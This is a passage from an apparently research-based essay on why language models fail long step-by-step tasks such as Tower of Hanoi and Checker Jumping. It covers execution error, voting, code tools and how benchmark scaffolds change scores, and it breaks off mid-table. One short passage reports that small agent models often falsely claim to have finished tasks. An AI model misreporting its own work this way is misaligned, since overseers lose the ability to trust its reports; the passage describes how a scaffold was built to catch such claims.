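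So the models probably already had the plan for one puzzle, and for the other they weren't given one that removed the need to search. The unchanged scores are therefore poor evidence that models can't follow an algorithm. A better test would supply a plan that the model could not have memorised and that determines every step.

### Small errors over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built such a test. They argue that Apple's models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and then failed in execution. Their mathematics starts from the step accuracy p, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. If p is the same at every step, errors are independent and the model never corrects one, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task that it completes with probability s satisfies p^H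 = s. Taking logarithms gives

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

Raising step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases the number of steps a model can complete half the time from 69 to 693. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can hide large gains.

Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the same assumptions give these chances of a perfect solution:

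| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time drops to 81% with one more disk, then to 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% as further disks are added. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model handles each move the same way as before.

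A sharp drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi therefore can't show whether a model is reasoning algorithmically or relying on brittle heuristics, though such graphs are commonly read that way. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested nine kinds of puzzle on models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, and again found sharp drops beyond a certain puzzle size. They take gradual decline as the sign of real algorithmic reasoning and abrupt collapse as the sign of brittle heuristics, but they also give the formula p^(2^N − 1) for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse.

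The formula also changes how to interpret the early first errors. If half of all eight-disk attempts go wrong by move 40, a constant error rate predicts that only about 1% will reach move 255 without an error. Early errors are good evidence against the token limit as the cause, but they are what accumulated error would produce.

To measure execution on its own, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the prompt named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The models were therefore given all the knowledge and planning the task needed. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15 turns with no errors. Larger models went more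 turns before making an error, although the task required no more knowledge or planning from them.

Step accuracy also declined as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption. The growing text was part of the cause. To look for another, the experimenters rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The experimenters call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. The largest non-reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect when the record was correct but still got worse when it contained errors. Hiding older turns from the models reduced the effect.

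However, self-conditioning may not explain Apple's results. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models did not refer back to those answers in their traces. But Apple's reasoning models wrote the whole solution in one go, so their earlier mistakes remained in the text they were continuing. Nobody has shown whether a reasoning model conditions on its own errors within a single long answer.

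The researchers also measured the longest list of words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under the constant-error formula, these correspond to step accuracies of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. At its step accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro would complete the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi about 62% of the time, yet it consistently failed at eight disks in the test by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. Either a Hanoi move is more error-prone than an addition or something besides step errors contributed to the failures. Step accuracy depends on both the model and the task, so a horizon measured on one task doesn't necessarily apply to another.

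### Why a constant error rate fits badly

Apple's own figures don't fit a constant error rate either. At a constant rate, if half the attempts at eight disks fail by move 40, about 42% should fail by move 31. But the five-disk puzzle takes 31 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It must have made far fewer errors per move with five disks than with eight.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a formula with this property. It is based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token. They compare an ideal model that never makes a mistake with a real one whose attention is slightly off. The difference between the two models' results is an error with a size and a direction, and the real model produces a wrong token when the size crosses a threshold,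 τ.

The error can point in q independent directions, roughly one for each plausible kind of wrong token. Along each direction its largest value during the answer follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σc, where c is the length of the task. Accuracy is the probability that the combined error stays below the threshold. With r = qσ²/τ², this works out as

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

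Here γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The formula has two parameters, q and the noise rate r. For q = 2 it reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case, with r = 0.0001, with a constant error rate chosen so that both curves agree at 100 steps.

| Length | Constant, independent errors | Two-parameter formula |
|---|---|---|
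| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

The new curve stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly because the errors are correlated. If the model's attention is slightly off for one digit or disk, it is off in the same way for all similar tokens in the text, so these small errors add up. Independent errors would partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum would grow only with the square root of the length.

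Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks included reversing a list, multiplication and several versions of addition. Their Tower of Hanoi task always used ten disks and asked only for the first c moves. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not work, and supplied a rule for which disk moves. At move n, the model writes n in binary and finds the last 1. If that 1 is in the kth place from the right, the kth-smallest disk moves. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

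This is a better test than Apple's because the rule leaves the model almost nothing to plan, and the solution length changes while the number of disks stays the same. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and followed the curve. The models therefore fail on long solutions even when they have the algorithm and the puzzle doesn't get bigger.

The authors conclude that the cause is accumulated random error and not a failure of reasoning. The evidence for the curve is good, but the evidence for the mechanism behind it is indirect, because they fitted r and q separately for each model and task and did not measure attention errors inside any model. Many processes produce curves that stay flat and then drop. By their own account, a version in which the errors are uncorrelated fits about as well. They prefer the correlated version because it gives smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret.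 (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, and the paper discloses this.)

The formula failed completely on ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. They wrote a prompt that forced it to split the numbers into digits and follow one procedure, and its accuracy then matched the formula's curve. So for this model, a supplied algorithm did change the pattern of errors. They also had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash treat each number as a polynomial, which attaches a label such as x³ to every digit and makes the digits easier to tell apart. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Testing Flash with only the ordinary prompt would have underestimated its ability.

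### Long arithmetic procedures

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) removed the puzzle. Their prompts contain two numbers and a list of instructions such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and the model has to work through the list and return the last value. Across 15 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to more than a trillion parameters, the share of correct first answers fell from 63% for 5-step procedures to 20% for 95-step procedures. All the models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling did not cause the decline. When a step could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones, average accuracy fell by another 24 points.

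These averages fall much more slowly with length than the simple formula implies. By that formula, a model that gets 63% at 5 steps has a step accuracy of 91% and would succeed about once in 6,500 attempts at 95 steps. The averages probably fall slowly because they mix very different cases. A model that struggles with the format fails at any length, while a strong model that only has to add may hardly fail at all.

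Many of the failures were not arithmetic slips. The share of replies with a readable answer fell by about 25 points between 5 and 95 steps, which could account for more than half of the 43-point drop. As the procedures got longer, models also wrote out fewer steps than the list contained. In the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the share of replies with the right number of steps dropped by 57 points. A program counted the steps by searching for their labels, so it would miss any unlabeled steps. Still, models seem to often skip or abandon part of a long procedure.

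Some of the difficulty also comes from the arithmetic. Scores were 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication produced values above 10^190, and Panda and colleagues compared answers to three decimal places. At that size and precision, a tiny rounding difference early in the procedure makes the final answer wrong even if the model has followed every instruction. Panda and colleagues did not test any commercial frontier models, so their results give little indication of how long a procedure the best current models can follow.

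### What accumulated error leaves open

These experiments make execution errors the best explanation for the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Models fail on long tasks even when the prompt supplies the whole plan, and each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a modest error rate eventually makes failure almost certain. If this is right, methods that catch or prevent errors, such as voting on each step or running code, should remove most of the failure. Execution errors would still limit what the model can do unaided. Much of the dispute over whether "reasoning" collapsed is about how to define the word, since Shojaee and colleagues count reliable execution as part of reasoning and Sinha and colleagues do not.

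River Crossing doesn't fit this explanation. The models Apple tested often went wrong by the fourth of 11 moves, too early for small errors to have added up. In a trace from the two-pair puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet misapplies the rule from the start. It rejects a legal crossing because it overlooks that the actor's own agent is waiting on the bank, and later accepts an illegal one. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models saw few examples of this puzzle in training. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

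It is also unclear why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks when it got past move 100 with ten. If the model had the same chance of error on every move, its first mistake should come at about the same point in both. Chance could explain some of the difference. The position of the first error varies between runs, so an average over 25 runs has a standard error of about a fifth of its value, and a drop from 100 to 50 is a little more than two standard errors. The researchers also picked this pair of sizes after looking at many. If the difference is real, the size of the puzzle matters as well as the length of the solution, perhaps because the model has to track more disks from the first move.

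The shrinking traces are the hardest result to explain by accumulated error, because a model that worked through the whole solution with occasional slips would write more as the puzzle grew. Lawsen's suggestion that models cut long answers short may explain some of the shrinking on the Tower of Hanoi. It works less well for the other puzzles, where solutions are much shorter but most of the models still wrote less near the point of collapse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that tokens per request fell on the largest puzzles, although each request asked for only a few moves. They interpret this as the model recognising that it can't solve the puzzle, but the token counts alone don't show that.

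An experimenter could use budget forcing, the method from *s1*, to make the model continue its trace and test whether the shorter traces cause failures or merely accompany them. The Apple team ran R1 on their own servers and could have done this, but they report no such test.

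## Experiments that split the task, add voting or add tools

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software can catch execution errors well enough for a model to finish a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, finished without a wrong move. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and gave it no tools.

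### One call per move

MAKER's software makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure. Under this procedure, the model should move disk 1 (the smallest) one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve that disk. Otherwise, the model should make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which the software copies into the next prompt. No prompt contains the history of the puzzle before the previous move.

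The software collects several replies for each move and counts them as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer is k votes ahead of every other, and the full run used k = 3. Before counting, it discards any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The format check also requires the new position to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it catches some real mistakes too.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, the division into steps and the number of steps, to study execution separately from what they call insight. They mention that models usually suggest the same strategy when the prompt doesn't include one, but the million-step run is no evidence that GPT-4.1 mini could have planned the solution. In a small follow-up on multiplication, which they call preliminary, the model also proposed how to split each problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes,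 it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

Before the full run, they measured error rates on single moves for several models and puzzle sizes. Small non-reasoning models did about as well as reasoning models, and the rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Apple's results had left open whether each move gets harder in a bigger puzzle. These measurements suggest that it doesn't when the model has a short prompt and is given the procedure.

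### How voting reduces errors

Suppose that replies are independent, that each is correct with probability p, and that all wrong replies are identical. A sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead and has n wrong votes must have n + k correct ones, so its probability is p^(n+k)(1−p)^n. Swapping the correct and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k, with probability p^n(1−p)^(n+k).

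The first sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever n is. Every sequence that the correct answer wins has a mirror image of this kind, so the correct answer is also (p/(1−p))^k times as likely to win overall. One of the two answers eventually wins, so their chances add up to 1, which gives

P(correct answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k).

A task of s steps then succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. For p = 0.99 and the 20-disk puzzle, the results are:

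| Lead required (k) | Chance that a vote goes wrong | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the average number of votes per step from about 3.1 to 4.1. With a third more calls, a run that would probably fail becomes nearly certain to succeed. Each additional vote of lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Meyerson and colleagues could use k = 3 because their model's error rate on replies of normal length was closer to one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with k = 3.

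Voting depends on splitting the task into small steps, because two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly, and long replies rarely do. If each call covered 1,000 moves and each move had a 99% chance of being correct, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct.

### Errors that repeat

The votes all come from one model reading the same prompt, so they may not be independent. A position that confuses the model once may confuse it every time. If the model is right only 60% of the time on one step, a vote with k = 3 gets that step right 77% of the time, so the whole run succeeds at most 77% of the time. A larger k would raise that limit. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, a larger k lowers the chance that the right answer wins, from 23% at k = 3 to under 2% at k = 10.

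MAKER came close to an error at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end. It took disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, although disk 2 was on top. The model wrote the resulting position in two different ways across these replies, so the software split the wrong votes between two answers.

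The pilot tests could easily have missed such steps. The model attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and never got the same step wrong twice, which the researchers took as a sign that errors were independent. However, the full puzzle could still contain about 300 such steps even if a sample of 10,000 showed none.

Discarding suspect replies mainly helped with these repeated errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate. The researchers also counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would be one or two such steps at most. There were many more when the software accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting, and fewer when it discarded such replies.

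### Steps that voting cannot fix

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that voting over isolated steps fails on the Checker Jumping puzzle. Apple had supplied only a blind search for this puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé's prompt instead explained how to recognise losing positions. Any legal move that avoids those positions leads to the shortest solution, so the models had almost nothing left to plan.

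On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. On Checker Jumping it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers on each side it got a few steps wrong more than half the time, which voting can't correct. Larger puzzles weren't always harder. With one call per move and voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers on each side, none with 15 and 96% with 16.

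o4-mini's usual mistake was to choose the right move and then write down the wrong board, leaving out one red checker from a long row of them. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. All checkers of a colour share the same letter, so the model has to copy a long run of identical symbols, whereas each Hanoi disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers but leave this to future work. If it worked, it would show that the notation made these steps hard and that they are very easy to fix.

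Their own method, LEAD, first requests several one-move replies and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it requests the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any reply that contradicts the move already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining replies.

An earlier start helps because the model tends to stay on track once it has written a correct position. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Sinha and colleagues had found the same effect in reverse, with a record full of errors leading to more errors.

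For o4-mini, the success rates over 50 runs were:

| Checkers per side | One call per move | With voting (k = 3) | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

When Pushkin and Abbé removed the replies that began at the earlier position, the success rate fell to 4% with 12 checkers and to zero with 13. LEAD used about 7 million tokens for the 195 moves of the 13-checker puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

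LEAD also fails if the first replies all agree on the same wrong move. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, this would have happened so often that the standard settings gave almost no chance of success. The researchers raised the number of first replies to 70 and reached a success rate of 80%. They knew this was necessary because they had the correct answer to every step, which someone using LEAD on a new problem would not have.

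### Playing move by move

Splitting a task does not always help. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both with thinking turned off, to a program that ran the Tower of Hanoi. The models moved one disk at a time, and the program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, yet they began to fail at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution in one reply.

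The models failed by returning to earlier positions, where they often repeated the moves they had made before, even though the prompt included the full history. With eight disks, about 40% of the continuations from a revisited position were repeats. Gemini 2.5 Pro had behaved similarly when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of it take turns.

Su and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning is largely following the most probable pattern. Their evidence for loops is reasonable, but the conclusion goes well beyond that evidence. They ran each puzzle once and tested no reasoning models in the interactive version. They also found that the models' choices became less like both optimal and random play as the puzzles grew. Any player who consistently follows a mistaken plan would produce that result, including one who reasons.

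The prompts probably explain much of the contrast with MAKER. MAKER's prompt gave a procedure that needs only the previous move and the current position. The prompt in the interactive study gave no procedure, so the models had to work out what to do from the middle of the puzzle, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the re-test with shorter requests. Since MAKER also added voting and hid the history, the two studies can't show how much the procedure alone contributed. The interactive study does show that keeping track of the disks for a model isn't enough by itself.

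Other interactive tests had better results. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved none of 30 puzzles when asked directly and 9 when it could check and correct its work. With extended thinking, checking helped it solve only about four more puzzles in a larger set of 84, which could be luck. For this model, repeated checking seems to have made up for much of the missing thinking.

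The information a model gets about a failure can matter as much as the chance to try again. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) placed Sol, an OpenAI model, in 24 puzzle positions that it could no longer win from, where the software rejected every move. In two thirds of the runs, Sol attributed the rejections to its own clicking and tried other targets. It recovered in only 8 runs. When the prompt included one true sentence explaining that the board needed recovery, Sol recovered in 23. On a second puzzle, no model recovered even with the hint.

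### Running code

A code interpreter can take over execution entirely. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested its effect on problems that models are very unlikely to have seen before. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

Each problem has a hidden formula made of many terms. Each term combines its own on/off switch with three of 12 data bits, and equals 1 only if all four are 1. The formula's output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The prompt lists the first g terms and 32 rows of bits with their outputs. In every row, the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off. The model has to find which three data bits are in that next term, out of 220 possible sets.

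To solve it, the model counts how many known terms equal 1 in each row and flips the output if that number is odd. The result is the value of the unknown term, whose three bits must all be 1 in every row where the term equals 1. The method is the same for any g, but a larger g requires more arithmetic. About half the known terms are switched on in each row, so 255 known terms require about 4,080 small evaluations, and even 99.9% accuracy per step would rarely be enough.

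The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without the provider's code-execution tool.

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's requests with code ended in server errors, but its score is still 88% if they count as failures. The samples are small, but the differences at 127 and 255 terms are too large to be chance. The test can't show where between 15 and 127 terms the models begin to fail. It also measures only one step at a time, because the researchers always supplied the correct earlier terms.

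Code might have helped because the models got more attempts, or because writing a program led them to the right method. Koplow and colleagues tested both explanations with two Qwen3 thinking models, of 4 and 30 billion parameters. After a model had solved a step with code at 31 known terms, they left its program and the output in the conversation, told the model it could no longer run code, and gave it the next step. Accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing, and up to three revisions didn't improve it.

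A working program therefore helped these models only when something ran it. This resembles Apple's experiment with a supplied algorithm, except that here the algorithm definitely worked and the model had written it. But both models were close to guessing without code at this size, so the result may not hold for a stronger model that can almost do the arithmetic unaided.

### Whether tool use counts as reasoning

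Researchers disagree about what a score measures once the model can run code. Pushkin and Abbé prohibited tools because they wanted to study models' "native abilities". Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program solves the Tower of Hanoi, but reply that they were not interested in obtaining solutions. On this view, a test with tools bypasses the ability in question, because an interpreter can print a million correct moves whether or not the model could carry them out itself.

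There is also some evidence that tools make the rest of a model's reasoning worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised final performance by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that models often relied too heavily on the tools' output and reasoned less deeply than without tools. Their reasoning also became less coherent as the number of tool calls rose, and tests that score only final answers would miss these problems.

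Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) take the opposite view in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, arguing that Apple's puzzles exposed a lack of tools more than a lack of reasoning. They report that a model with tools solved a puzzle it had failed without them. Koplow and colleagues also treat writing the program as part of reasoning, since the model has to work out what to compute before an interpreter can run it.

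The strength of this evidence depends on the program. The Tower of Hanoi programs in Lawsen's test may have come from training data, but a model can't recall the answer to a randomly generated formula, so success there is better evidence that it found a suitable method. But a program that works for 15 terms works equally well for 255, so the problem stops getting harder for the model as the formula grows. Steady accuracy with code is therefore not evidence that the model can follow a longer chain of reasoning.

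| Design | What the model still has to do | What success would support |
|---|---|---|
| One call per move, supplied strategy, voting (Meyerson and colleagues) | Apply a known rule to one position | Software can remove the execution errors that build up over a long task |
| Move-by-move play, no supplied strategy (Su and colleagues) | Find a plan and keep to it | The model can plan when it doesn't have to track the position |
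| Request for a standard program (Lawsen) | Recall or write the program | The model has the algorithm in some form |
| Code execution on random formulas (Koplow and colleagues) | Find a method and program it | The model can find the method, and execution was the main obstacle |

Better scores with a tool don't guarantee that the model used what the tool returned. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) intervened on the image tool calls of six models, across five benchmarks, to see which calls affected the answer. Some models called tools without using the results, and a minority of cases accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. To attribute a gain to a tool, testers need a control of this kind, or one like the experiment that left the program in the conversation and switched off the interpreter.

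## Benchmark comparisons of one model in several scaffolds

Voting, one-move prompts and code interpreters, which greatly changed results on puzzles, are all parts of a scaffold. Agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a task by calling tools over many steps, require one, so every score depends on both the model and its scaffold. To measure the scaffold's contribution, researchers run the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds.

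### What a scaffold decides

A scaffold builds the prompt, runs the tools and determines when to stop. It also parses the model's replies, handles retries and summarises long histories, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. How it does each of these things can change a score even when the model stays the same.

More tools don't always help. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a report from the hosting company Vercel, whose agent went from 80% to 100% on its tasks when the developers cut its tools from 15 to two.

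τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, comes with four scaffolds. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that one scaffold's parsing rules end the episode if the model writes a malformed tool call, while another's let it continue.

The same researchers show how much a scaffold can do by itself. In their ComtradeBench, an agent downloads records from a deliberately unreliable service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. With it, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then had the models do these steps themselves and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. On one task, four of seven models got perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1 and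 the other two scored zero.

GPT-4o's failures came from how it handled an error message. It always began by requesting page 0 of a list that starts at page 1, and the error message included a flag suggesting a retry. In 16 of 30 follow-up runs, it repeated the same request and never got any data. In the other 14, it tried page 1 and solved the task. A scaffold that corrected the page number or sent a clearer error message would probably have hidden this weakness.

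Shortening the history can also break a run. In an experiment on the GAIA benchmark, described below, the software dropped old tool results to save space, including web addresses that the model had found. Anthropic's API then rejected requests to fetch those pages, and 314 runs ended in an error.

When a scaffold stops too early, the run counts as a failure even though more work might have succeeded. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, tested this with small models that run on a laptop and often claim to have finished when the required file doesn't exist. Their scaffold checks the working folder and rejects false claims of completion. Switching off five of its six checks lowered the score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.064 to 0.246. Putting the same instruction in the prompt did not make up for the loss. Wang and Huang built the scaffold, but they ran this test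 on 18 tasks that they had not used to design it.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each. Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting data, which guards against choosing hypotheses to fit the results.

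In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and then judges the answer, which it can send back for more work. In Planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools and is then given a fresh prompt to follow that plan. The Level 2 scores below count runs that ended in an error as wrong, except that the last column leaves out runs that ended in the web-address error.

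| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap (points) | Gap without the error runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

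Starace registered four hypotheses. One predicted that at least one model's Level 1 scores would differ by 10 points or more between scaffolds. Haiku's scores easily confirmed this, at 46% with ReAct and with Planner-Actor-Rater but only 23% with Planner-then-executor. Another predicted that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1. It did beat ReAct on Level 2 for the Claude models, although Sonnet's advantage was clear only when runs with errors were excluded. For Gemini and GPT-5.5, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. A third predicted that Planner-then-executor would help most on questions with attached documents. It didn't, but only 16 questions had such attachments.

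The remaining hypothesis was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the error runs excluded, the gap between scaffolds on Level 1 shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace concludes that the hypothesis fails because Opus, the strongest Claude model, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

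That conclusion rests on leaving out the error runs, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. But they were probably harder than average, because the error tended to occur after the software had cut a long history. With Planner-Actor-Rater, 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 runs ended this way. The scaffold's advantage over ReAct is 14 points if all 43 would have failed, 23 if they would have succeeded at ReAct's rate of 56%, and 31 if all would have succeeded. So the effect is large, but the 28 points found by leaving these runs out is probably too high.

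ReAct also differed in its tools, with a web browser that the model had to steer instead of the search tool and text editor in the other two scaffolds. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, and their Level 2 scores differed by 20 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini, 4 for Opus and GPT-5.5, and 2 for Sonnet. This cleaner comparison is closer to the original prediction because Haiku, the weakest model, depends most on the scaffold, but Gemini still doesn't fit the prediction.

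Starace describes reasoning as off for every model, but the software did not change the reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has no off setting, probably reasoned anyway. The Claude models may have gained more from Planner-Actor-Rater because a written plan gave them some of the reasoning they otherwise lacked. Nobody has tested this, and the gaps could be quite different with reasoning on.

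Finally, the gap for GPT-5.5 may be due to chance. Starace treats it as borderline evidence of an effect because its confidence interval narrowly excludes zero. But the gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so it cannot be negative and will almost always be above zero, even if the scaffolds are equally good.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

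The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at the "none" setting, so most of this gain probably came from keeping and condensing the earlier conversation, including any working the model wrote in its visible replies.

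OpenAI used the higher figure, 99.9%, in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* and said that the model "saturates" the benchmark. News reports then compared this figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the same comparison in its launch coverage, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

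OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its scores. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

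The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model runs under the same conditions. Those conditions may still penalise some models more than others, since a model that relies heavily on its earlier reasoning loses more when the software discards that reasoning. The 99.9% figure is more useful to developers who build on OpenAI's API with these features switched on, and to anyone who wants to know whether Astra can solve such games at all.

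### Scaffold effects and noise on τ-bench

The 37-point difference for Astra is far too large to be noise, but many reported scaffold effects are much smaller. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in all four of τ-bench's scaffolds, with one attempt at each of 15 customer-service tasks. These are the average scores:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
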